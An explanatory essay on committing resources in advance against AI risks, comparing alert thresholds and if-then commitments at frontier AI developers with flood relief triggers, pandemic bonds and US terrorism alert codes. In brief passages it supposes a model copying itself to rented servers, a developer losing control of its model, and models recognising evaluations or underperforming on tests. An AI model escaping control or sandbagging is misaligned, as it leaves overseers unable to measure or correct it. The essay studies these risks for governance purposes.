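# Committing resources in advance against AI risks: alert levels, triggers and the limits of capability forecasts

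## What it means to commit a response before the risk arrives

A company that builds large AI models expects its next one, due within a year, to give real help to people carrying out cyberattacks. Nobody can test the model yet because it does not exist. The company needs months to hire evaluators who could judge the danger, and longer to build safeguards that would keep attackers from using the model. If it spends now, it may pay for protection against a danger that never comes, but if it waits for proof, the safeguards may not be ready in time. The company can instead make a pre-commitment, which is a decision made in advance to take a stated action or release stated resources if a stated condition is met. Governments make similar decisions about emergency staff, legal powers and computing power.

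Any such plan has six parts. The warning is the information that reaches the company, such as a forecast by its own researchers, a test score or a report of an attack. The trigger is the condition that information must meet to put the plan into effect; without one, staff can argue over a worrying score for weeks. The action is what the company then does, such as restricting the model to vetted customers. The response resources are the money, staff, computing power, model access, legal authority and time that the company has set aside for evaluation or mitigation. The fifth part is someone with the authority to declare that the trigger has been met and to spend those resources. The sixth is a rule for ending the alert, because restrictions with no stated end tend to become permanent or to lapse when people tire of them.

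A response plan can easily leave authority and resources vague. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that a state needs to know well before a crisis who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, as in their example, the state would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown.

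Governments can also commit resources in advance and leave open whether to act. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want the world to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development before anyone has agreed to use them. They favour an eventual halt, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course. But their case for having the means ready does not depend on that view, since a government that doubts it may still want to be able to stop a project in an emergency.

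### Forecasts, measurements and incidents as triggers

Triggers rely on different evidence. Choosing one largely means trading certainty against lead time, which is the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability or harm.

A forecast trigger responds to a prediction of how likely a capability or harm is within a stated period. The company above would be using one if it began hiring as soon as its researchers put the chance of a dangerous model within twelve months at, say, 10%. This kind of trigger gives the most lead time, but it also causes the most false alarms, in which the plan starts and the risk never arrives. It also can't be more reliable than the forecasts it uses.

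A measured trigger responds to a test result on an existing model, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of whether the capability will arrive. The test may still miss a capability the model has. Lead time shrinks to the gap between the test and the release, or less if harm can start inside the company, for instance if someone steals the model before release.

An incident trigger starts the planned response only after an incident has happened. It rests on the firmest evidence of the three triggers, but it leaves no time to protect the first victims, only later ones. Legal definitions can delay the response further. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response, and compared the criteria with existing law. They found that the European Union's AI Act and California's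 SB 53, a law on frontier AI models, mostly require harm before a duty to report begins. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer may never see that harm, because it happens outside its systems.

Public health offers an alternative. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must give notice of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events in the same way: weight theft, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They justify this by three conditions: a narrow window for intervention, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm, and no single actor who can see both the danger and the damage. They also count near misses, events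 that could easily have become incidents. In their exercise, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents produced an alert under the near-miss criterion even though it had done little harm. Because the same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, the exercise is only weak evidence of how often the definitions would fail, although it is good evidence of where they fail. The team worries most that a risk will arrive without any trigger having fired in time.

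### If-then commitments

The best-known form of pre-commitment in AI relies on measured triggers. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes it this way: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if needed to ensure this. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023. By September 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a fairly detailed framework of this kind.

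The "if" in such a commitment is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards become necessary. A usable threshold needs to be detailed, as Karnofsky's example shows. It describes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if it can advise that person well enough to give him a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

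Such a commitment sets no date, so someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign the same text. The sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the tests. Mengesha and colleagues describe this in terms of tripwires, with evaluations that detect the capability's arrival and do not have to predict it.

Such a commitment therefore depends on measurement. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific, in this case something dangerous. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler still, such as questions about chemistry and biology that are strictly easier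 than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that passes may or may not manage it. For this reason, some developers act when a model reaches an alert threshold, a score set below the capability threshold to give early warning, and call the distance between the two a safety buffer.

Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may score too low because testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means using better prompts, further training or extra tools to bring out the most it can do. It may score too high because it memorised similar problems during training. Some evaluators also report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours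 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A time horizon does not directly measure whether the work a model can complete is dangerous.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer's obligation doesn't depend on a forecast, but its budget and hiring plans still do. The safeguards have to exist on the day the test comes back positive, so the developer must start building them earlier, based on a guess about the date. Karnofsky himself says in the Carnegie Endowment paper that a company that expects the capability in N years should staff its teams so that the restrictions are ready by then. In its early framework, OpenAI made the forecast part of the trigger by promising to harden security if a model reached "high" risk or if OpenAI forecast that it would.

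Other risks have no moment at which a trigger could fire. Karnofsky concedes that this method works poorly for harms that build up over many small incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from conversations with AI systems, and propose watching for an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

### Reasons for binding oneself, and the price

The plainest reason for a company to commit to a response in advance, rather than decide when the time comes, is speed. Staff who have already agreed on their jobs don't spend the first days of an emergency working out who may switch off what. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness among its proposals. It proposes them in large part to make clear who contains an incident, who reports it and to whom.

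A public promise also gives regulators, customers and employees something to hold the company to. This matters most when the model is finished and a rival has just released one, because arguments for delay then carry the least weight within the company. A rule written before anyone had a launch date to defend gives some protection against that pressure.

It is hard to say how much protection such a commitment gives. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who worked on Anthropic's policy of this kind and led its revision, believes that the company's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) better than they would have without something like the policy, at least for the misuses that its strongest filters target. Researchers gave the filters priority largely because the policy created pressure for them. Much of the rest of the work was coordinating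 busy people in many departments to run the filters in production, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and rule on exemptions. This is an insider's judgement, with no comparison company to check it against. He adds that he is unsure the goal deserved all the effort it got, which makes his account more credible than unqualified praise would be.

The same post acknowledges a downside to such commitments. Anthropic's policy implied that more capable models would need protection even against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that on the expected timescale without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. When crossing a threshold would have such consequences, everyone has a motive not to find that a model has crossed it, so a badly chosen commitment can corrupt the measurement it relies on. Karnofsky does not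 think the company made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare its systems below the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first because the old pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. They came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes a lot. A voluntary commitment can direct staff and money towards a goal the company can reach, but it is much less likely to hold when keeping it would mean falling behind competitors. Mengesha and colleagues draw the same conclusion about commitments that nobody verifies or enforces. Escape clauses that release a developer from its promise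 if a less careful rival is about to overtake it make the promise easier to keep, but also less informative to anyone relying on it.

The remaining cost is money wasted on evaluators who have nothing to find, or on filters against a capability that stalls. Any plan that starts early will waste some money this way, and weather forecasting has a simple rule for how much waste to accept.

### How likely is likely enough

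Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model to work by Ångström in 1922. Let C be the cost of a protective action, L the loss that the action prevents, and p the probability of the harmful event. Acting costs C whether or not the event comes. Not acting costs L if it comes and nothing if it stays away, which over many occasions averages pL. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when C is less than pL, or

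p > C/L.

L includes only the loss that protection can prevent. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, separate this loss from the damage that happens even with protection. That damage is the same with or without protection, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two.

The ratios Richardson collects from real decisions are low: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard grower with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the crop when the chance of damage exceeds 2%.

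Suppose the AI developer could take three measures, each of which would prevent a separate $40 million of damage from the same event. All figures here are invented.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Avoidable loss (L) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an outside incident team on call | 0.4 million | 40 million | 1% |
| Build filters and monitoring for cyber requests | 4 million | 40 million | 10% |
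| Hold back general release for some months | 20 million | 40 million | 50% |

The last column implies tiers of alert. As the forecast probability rises, the developer adds measures from cheapest to most expensive, starting the cheap ones while the danger is still improbable. A single alarm for all three would have to go off either at 1%, when the developer would waste money on an early delay, or at 50%, when it would be late to hire the incident team.

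Following the rule with a low trigger means accepting many false alarms. If the forecast is exactly 1% on a hundred separate occasions, the developer pays 0.4 million each time, or 40 million in all, and prevents on average one loss of 40 million. The developer breaks even with 99 false alarms for every loss prevented. A single false alarm or a single success is therefore poor evidence of whether a plan is sound.

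The ratios also vary between users, which is an argument for publishing probabilities. A forecaster who gives only a yes or no chooses one threshold for everybody. In Richardson's data, yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were useful only to users with a ratio between about 0.2 and 0.6.

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can use a system's past record to correct its bias. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an event happens 40% of the time when half of a set of computer forecasts predict it, so the forecaster issues a probability of 40%. AI developers have no comparable record for new capabilities. If the developer's researchers estimate 15% when the true probability is 5%, the developer spends 4 million on filters to prevent an expected loss of 2 million.

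The rule also needs a known loss. Zhu and colleagues note that some losses, such as loss of life, cannot be expressed in money. For a catastrophe on the scale that worries Barnett and Scher, L is so large that C/L approaches zero, and the rule justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability. The decision then depends on whether anyone can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, which the rule cannot help with. The rule also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average expense over the long run, but a firm that a single loss would bankrupt has reason to act sooner.

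The threshold for building the filters also depends on how well they work. If they stop only half the damage they are meant to stop, the avoidable loss falls to 20 million and the threshold doubles to 20%.

This simple form of the rule compares acting now with never acting, but a developer can often wait for the next forecast or test. Waiting is worthwhile when the new information will be much more precise and the delay adds little to the cost. Holding back a release is a case where waiting makes sense, because it is expensive and the developer can decide on it the day a test result comes in. Hiring evaluators is cheap by comparison but takes months, so a developer that waits for the test result will not have them when it needs them. The same plan can reasonably use a forecast to trigger recruitment and a test result to trigger the delayed release.

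## Alert systems outside AI: flood relief, pandemic bonds and terrorism warnings

Relief agencies in Bangladesh already begin cheap preparations on an early forecast of flooding and pay out money only on a later, more reliable one. Aid workers call this forecast-based financing. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues proposed it in *Forecast-based financing* (2015) because disaster work went mostly into long-term prevention or relief after the event. Agencies regularly overlooked the days between a warning and a disaster, when people can still evacuate.

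### A flood protocol, step by step

To get funding based on a forecast, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society first writes an early action protocol, which sets out who will act, when, where and with what funds. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Red Cross Red Crescent FbF Practitioners Manual*, ideally no decisions remain once the forecast meets the trigger. Reaching that point takes a society about one and a half to two years, including training.

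The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society has such a protocol for the Jamuna river. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved it in 2021 for five years, with a budget of 349,920 Swiss francs. *EAP Bangladesh Floods August 2021* (IFRC, 2021) allocates 21,909 francs to supplies bought in advance, 68,579 to keeping the society ready and 259,432 to early action. IFRC releases the early action money automatically when the triggers are met.

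The preparation trigger uses a global flood model, which produces 51 forecasts of the river's flow at one gauging station 15 days ahead. If at least half show the flow staying above a one-in-five-year level for three days, volunteers start listing the households most at risk. The payment trigger uses the national flood centre's five-day forecast. If the centre expects the water to stay 0.85 metres above the government's danger level for three days, which happens about once in ten years, the society sends cash to 4,200 households. It also hires boats for evacuation, spreads warnings and gives first aid.

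IFRC expects two in five of the early alerts to be false. That rate is easy to accept under the cost-loss rule, because an early alert commits the society to little more than volunteers' time. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025), forecasts met the preparation trigger on 9 July 2024, and volunteers recorded the details of about 5,800 households within days. On 14 July the forecast showed the water falling, so a committee of the society decided not to pay. The alert had cost about 11,000 of the 259,432 francs, and the society kept the lists for the next flood.

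It is less clear that this was just a false alarm. The United Nations has its own scheme on the same river, which UN Bangladesh says was triggered on 4 July. The Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024) reported that the UN's emergency fund then released $6.2 million to reach 400,000 people. Two agencies watching the same river had therefore made opposite decisions about paying. In September IFRC launched an appeal for 7.5 million francs for people hit by the monsoon floods, though this does not prove that the Red Crescent's trigger missed a flood on the Jamuna. The activation report also dates the flood's impact to 9 July, the same day as the early alert, so the alert probably did not give the planned 15 days of notice. The Red Crescent now wants to register households before the flood season.

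The unspent money stayed with the plan. Under IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update #1* (2026), it covers the 2026 monsoon up to 31 October, while the society works on a version of the plan that includes a second river.

### Cash paid before the flood of July 2020

The best test of whether early money helps comes from a UN pilot on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* treats the frequency of false alarms as part of choosing a forecast. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), on 26 June 2020. Forecasts met its readiness trigger on 4 July and its activation trigger on 11 July. From 14 July the World Food Programme sent 23,434 very poor households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food, through mobile wallets. On average the money arrived seven days before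 the water peaked where they lived. After the severe flood of 2019, cash from the UN fund that financed the pilot had arrived 100 days after the peak.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares households selected for the cash with households in the same villages that were left out, because the researchers could not choose recipients at random in an emergency. The programme had time to contract only one mobile-wallet company, bKash, so it left out households on its lists whose bKash account was missing, inactive or wrongly recorded. The researchers interviewed by phone, 10 to 12 weeks later, 6,803 of the selected households and 2,235 of those left out.

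| Outcome | Left out | Selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The result in the last row is the most striking and the least certain. It comes from a smaller survey, five months after the flood, that asked people to recall how they had eaten in July. The relative reduction is 62%, but *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put it at 36%. The other effects are modest. Selected households lost somewhat less property, but they did not borrow less, and their adults ate no better after three months. At five months the adults did eat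 better, but the households left out had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Selected households were slightly better educated, and nobody had recorded incomes or assets before the flood. When the team looked only at respondents with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the results for preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant. The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of a warning, since people may have taken an unexpected payment as a sign that a flood was coming. The Red Crescent's evaluation of its own payments in the same flood, which IFRC cites, was more positive. It found that recipients lost 9% of their cows and calves, against 22% in the comparison group, whereas Pople and colleagues found no clear difference in losses of large animals.

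For anyone planning a response, the study's main limitation is that it compares early cash with no cash. This fairly reflects people's situation during the three-month wait for ordinary relief, but it cannot show whether cash a week after the flood's peak would have worked nearly as well. If so, the agencies could have paid without a forecast and avoided its errors. Among households paid on 14 July, those with more days' notice did slightly better on two measures, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

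Pople and colleagues also argue that a false alarm in this scheme still does some good, because the money goes to poor families who spend most of it on food.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility used a demanding incident trigger. The Bank launched it in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed at least 11,300 people while governments were slow to raise money. A "cash window" held donors' money, which a steering body could release at its discretion. From July 2017, an "insurance window" offered up to $425 million more through bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Donors paid premiums that helped fund the bond investors' return. If an outbreak met the conditions, the investors lost some or all of their capital and the money went to poor countries.

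For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries;
- more than one country had 20 or more deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, according to an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

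These conditions protected investors from losing money over a local outbreak, a rumour or a disease that was already fading. AIR could check all of them against World Health Organization (WHO) data, so neither the Bank nor a government in need could obtain a payout by arguing for one. Without such protection, few investors would have bought the bonds, or they would have demanded a higher return. But almost every condition that protected investors also required more people to fall ill before the bonds paid out.

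The Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people before it ended in June 2020. The insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and hardly any of the victims died abroad. The cash window had provided $11.4 million for a separate outbreak earlier in 2018, and it gave $50 million for this one in 2019. The trade publication Artemis, in *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response*, reported the approval of up to $20 million while the bonds remained untriggered. The remaining $30 million went directly to the WHO, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility pays out additional US$30 million* (2019). The cash window relied on a committee's judgement and could transfer money within days of approval, though it had far less to give than the insurance.

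COVID-19 did meet the conditions. The 12 weeks, counted from China's first report to the WHO, ended in late March 2020. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, but AIR needed the following week's figures to confirm this and did not report until mid-April. On 20 April, Strohecker (2020), in *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout*, wrote that it was still unclear when the funds would arrive. A week later the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last transfers went out by 30 September. The payout was less than half of the advertised cover because coronaviruses could draw on all $150 million of one class of bonds and swaps but only a sixth of the other, which was worth $275 million and designed mainly for influenza.

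The Bank defends the scheme as insurance against the worst case, with a cash window for smaller emergencies. It chose the triggers with the WHO, using historical data on the diseases covered. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and poor countries received nearly twice that in grants. The Bank also points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, 0.62% of the world total, so the money came early in their own epidemics.

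This last argument has some force, but the percentage overstates it. Countries that could test few people reported few cases. The figure also implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, roughly the count at the end of March, four weeks before the steering body allocated any money. The donors' return on their premiums shows that this particular insurance contract paid off. Critics, however, were asking whether help came in time to contain an outbreak. The rules made that difficult from the start, because no country could use the money for preparedness and a neighbour that the disease had not yet reached could not receive any. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) notes that the bonds had already come under scrutiny over Ebola. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020 and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

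### The US colour codes

American terrorism alerts had almost the opposite fault. President George W. Bush set up the Homeland Security Advisory System by directive in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. It ranked the risk of an attack in five colours: green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. Officials chose the colour based on their reading of the intelligence and published no test for changing it. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each level, but states, cities and companies could decide for themselves what to do, and the public heard little more than advice to stay vigilant.

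The national level started at yellow and never fell below it, so green and blue went unused for nine years. Between September 2002 and January 2004 the government raised it to orange five times, each time lowering it again after ten days to a month. The public usually could not tell whether an alert had foiled an attack or whether there had been no attack to foil, so people could not learn from experience how seriously to take the next alert.

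Ending an alert proved even harder. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners, the Department of Homeland Security raised the level to red for flights from Britain and to orange for all other commercial flights. It lifted the red alert within days, but aviation remained at orange until the government scrapped the colours in 2011. An official who lowers an alert takes the blame if an attack follows, while airports, police forces and passengers bear the burden of leaving it in place, so without an end date the official's safe choice is to do nothing. After nearly five years, orange was the normal state of an airport and gave nobody a reason to do anything new. A panel that reviewed the system for the department in 2009 found that the public was indifferent to it at best and lacked confidence in it at worst.

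The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011. It began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, explain what the authorities were doing, and recommend steps for the public. It would expire on a stated date unless officials extended it. This fixed the worst defects of the old system, but the department then issued no alerts for more than four years, because no threat met the standard. The trigger was strict enough to be credible, but officials still needed a way to warn people about threats that fell below it. In December 2015 the department added a looser category, the bulletin, to describe general dangers such as attacks by people whom terrorist groups had inspired online.

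### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, uses the COVID-19 pandemic, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the 2008 financial crisis to argue that governments should prepare emergency powers over AI in advance. The powers would take effect automatically under stated conditions and let officials demand data or temporarily restrict a system's operation, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. The institute also wants states to draft international agreements before a crisis creates the will to sign them. Its model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American officials had fully drafted the amendment years before governments agreed to it.

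Automatic activation would spare a government the argument over whether a situation is bad enough to act. But the pandemic bonds were also automatic, and the result depended entirely on the conditions their designers had written. To avoid both the bonds' delay and the vagueness of the colour codes, a government could follow the flood protocol by taking a modest step on weak evidence and a costly one on stronger evidence. It could also keep a small fund, as the Bank did, for a committee to spend at its discretion on emergencies the drafters did not foresee.

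AI developers would find it much harder than flood agencies to be confident in their forecasts, because they have no record against which to check a forecast of a new capability. The IFRC can estimate that two in five alerts will be false because analysts can compare the model's forecasts with what the river did. Pople and colleagues credit the Bangladesh results to decades of investment in hydrology and to favourable geography, and they warn that the benefits shrink as forecasts get worse. They do not know how accurate a forecast must be for acting early to work better than responding quickly after a flood.

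Measurement is also less neutral for AI. The people who would have to pay if the government's gauge on the Jamuna read high do not control it, and AIR worked from WHO statistics. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what their AI systems can do and how they fail. An outside agent could certify a trigger only if the developer supplied the data, and the developer may have the most to lose from a positive finding. Chatham House suggests that third parties monitor AI systems through their public interfaces in the meantime, but this would miss whatever a company has not released.

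False alarms may also be more wasteful in AI than in flood relief. A family that receives cash in a year without a flood can still buy food with it. Some AI precautions are similarly useful after a false alarm, such as repairing software weaknesses that human attackers could exploit anyway, but delaying a model because of a danger that never comes brings much less benefit.

Finally, flood relief agencies can wait for the water to fall, and an expiry date suits a warning about a particular terrorist plot. But a dangerous AI capability is unlikely to go away once several developers have it, so an expiry date alone could lift restrictions while the danger was still growing. A sensible rule for ending an AI alert would have to depend on the state of the defences, such as whether hospitals and power companies had repaired the weaknesses that the new models could find.

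## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: safeguards and alerts set by capability level

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both rely mainly on measured triggers. Each company tests its own models, decides for itself whether one has reached a dangerous level of ability, and has published an outline of what it will do if one has. Google DeepMind's plan is closer to the Bangladesh flood protocol because it sets an early alert below the threshold for costly measures.

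### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". To define one, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. It has levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for speeding up AI research.

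Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a critical level. Staff give the model extra tools and computing power so that the test reflects what other people could build with it. They run a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeat it if a later version has gained enough ability to undermine the case for release. The alert threshold should catch any model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on expert judgement as well as test scores, and Google says it may move the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

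After an alert, staff assess how far the model is from the critical level, consult outside experts "as needed" and draw up a response plan. Most plans focus on protecting the model's weights from theft and on deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring. But if Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable because an alert that goes off for every new model soon becomes uninformative, as the orange threat level did at American airports. But because the threshold can move, an alert commits Google to an analysis and not to any particular safeguard or sum of money. Google might not choose the safeguards until a model reaches the critical level, because it cannot always tell in advance which ones will be appropriate.

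Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company. Google does not require this for further development or internal use. In judging the risk, Google may consider whether similarly capable models with few protections are already public, in which case its own release would add little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer does the same, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

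Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A tracked level requires its own assessment and safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a critical level may be near. In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes this change and the stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals. The reviewer's main complaint is that Google does not say who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

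### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

Google's June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models describes a test that triggered an alert. Under the framework in force at the time, a model reached the first critical level for help with cyberattacks if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google tested for this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find hidden information. The challenges covered skills attackers need, including reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection. The model had many attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution. This scoring suits a warning test because real attackers can also keep trying.

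Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach it within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place, as the alert was designed to prompt it to do. But the report did not give the plan's contents, budget or staffing, so nobody outside Google could tell how much of the faster work was new.

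In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, did not reach the critical level. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set, but completed none of a new, harder set of 13 from start to finish. The critical level had not arrived within the few months that Google had thought possible. This does not show that the first alert was a mistake, because Google had said only that the level might arrive, and early work on cyber safeguards was likely to be useful later anyway. The more worrying problem is that, within two model generations, the original set had almost no room left to measure further progress. Without the harder set, Google would have had much less evidence that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the critical level.

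Google has since published far more. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers independent outside testing, a trusted-access programme and a check for deliberate underperformance on weapons tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026), welcomes the report's 217 pages and notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He also complains that he often could not tell what a score meant. Even a long report does little to help outsiders check a trigger unless they can see which result would have set it off.

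### How early the alert has to come

An alert threshold has to leave enough time to notice the danger and respond. Suppose that danger begins when a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, about one working week for a skilled person. The developer tests every three months and needs four months after an alert to finish its safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold on one test, and the developer doesn't find out that the model has passed it until the next test three months later. Because the safeguards then take another four months, the alert threshold must be at least seven months of progress below the danger level.

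Let D be the danger level, t the time between tests, b the time needed to build the safeguards and T the time in which the horizon doubles. The highest alert threshold that still leaves enough time is

A = D × 2^(−(t + b)/T).

With D at 40 hours and t + b at seven months, the answer depends heavily on T, and published estimates of T vary as widely as those in the table. The last column shows what happens to a developer that assumed a T of seven months and left its alert at 20 hours.

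| Horizon doubles every | Highest workable alert | Safeguards ready if the alert stays at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20 hours | Just in time |
| 4 months | About 12 hours | 3 months late |
| 89 days | About 7.6 hours | 4 months late |

In the last row, the horizon grows from 20 to 40 hours in 89 days, so it reaches the dangerous level about two days before the next test.

The developer can change the other terms. If the horizon doubles every four months, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the workable alert level from about 12 hours to about 17. With quarterly testing, doing three of the four months of building in advance raises it to 20 hours. A higher alert level means fewer false alarms, but the developer has to pay for the early building before any alert goes off.

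The formula works only if tests reveal everything a model can do. If weak elicitation brings out only half of a model's ability, a model that scores 12 hours has a true horizon of 24 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, the danger level is then just under three months away, which is too little time to build the safeguards. The developer would have to halve the alert threshold to about 6 hours to allow for this. Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, because they may behave differently during them. Zvi reports that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, although he finds it unclear how much this affects the results.

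It also assumes steady growth. A new training method might take the horizon from 11 hours to 45 between two tests, past both the alert and the danger level. Growth can also speed up after the developer has set the alert. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (its range was 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. If a doubling time of seven months fell to three and a half, an alert at 20 hours would have to move to 10 to give the same warning time.

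The 40-hour figure is the least certain number, because a time horizon does not measure danger directly. If danger begins at 20 hours, every alert in the table is twice as high as it should be. The calculation also covers only the developer's own models. If a rival with weaker safeguards reaches the dangerous level first, the developer's timetable will not protect the public.

### Anthropic's safety levels and its promise to pause

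Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 addressed much the same problem, but measured the buffer in computing power rather than months. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2, which included Anthropic's own models at the time, was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own at a low level. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training a model that reached ASL-3.

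In this first version, a level described both a model's abilities and the protections it needed. Anthropic later separated the two. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, quotes the terms Anthropic adopted. A "Capability Threshold" marks the point at which protections must become stronger, and "Required Safeguards" are the protections.

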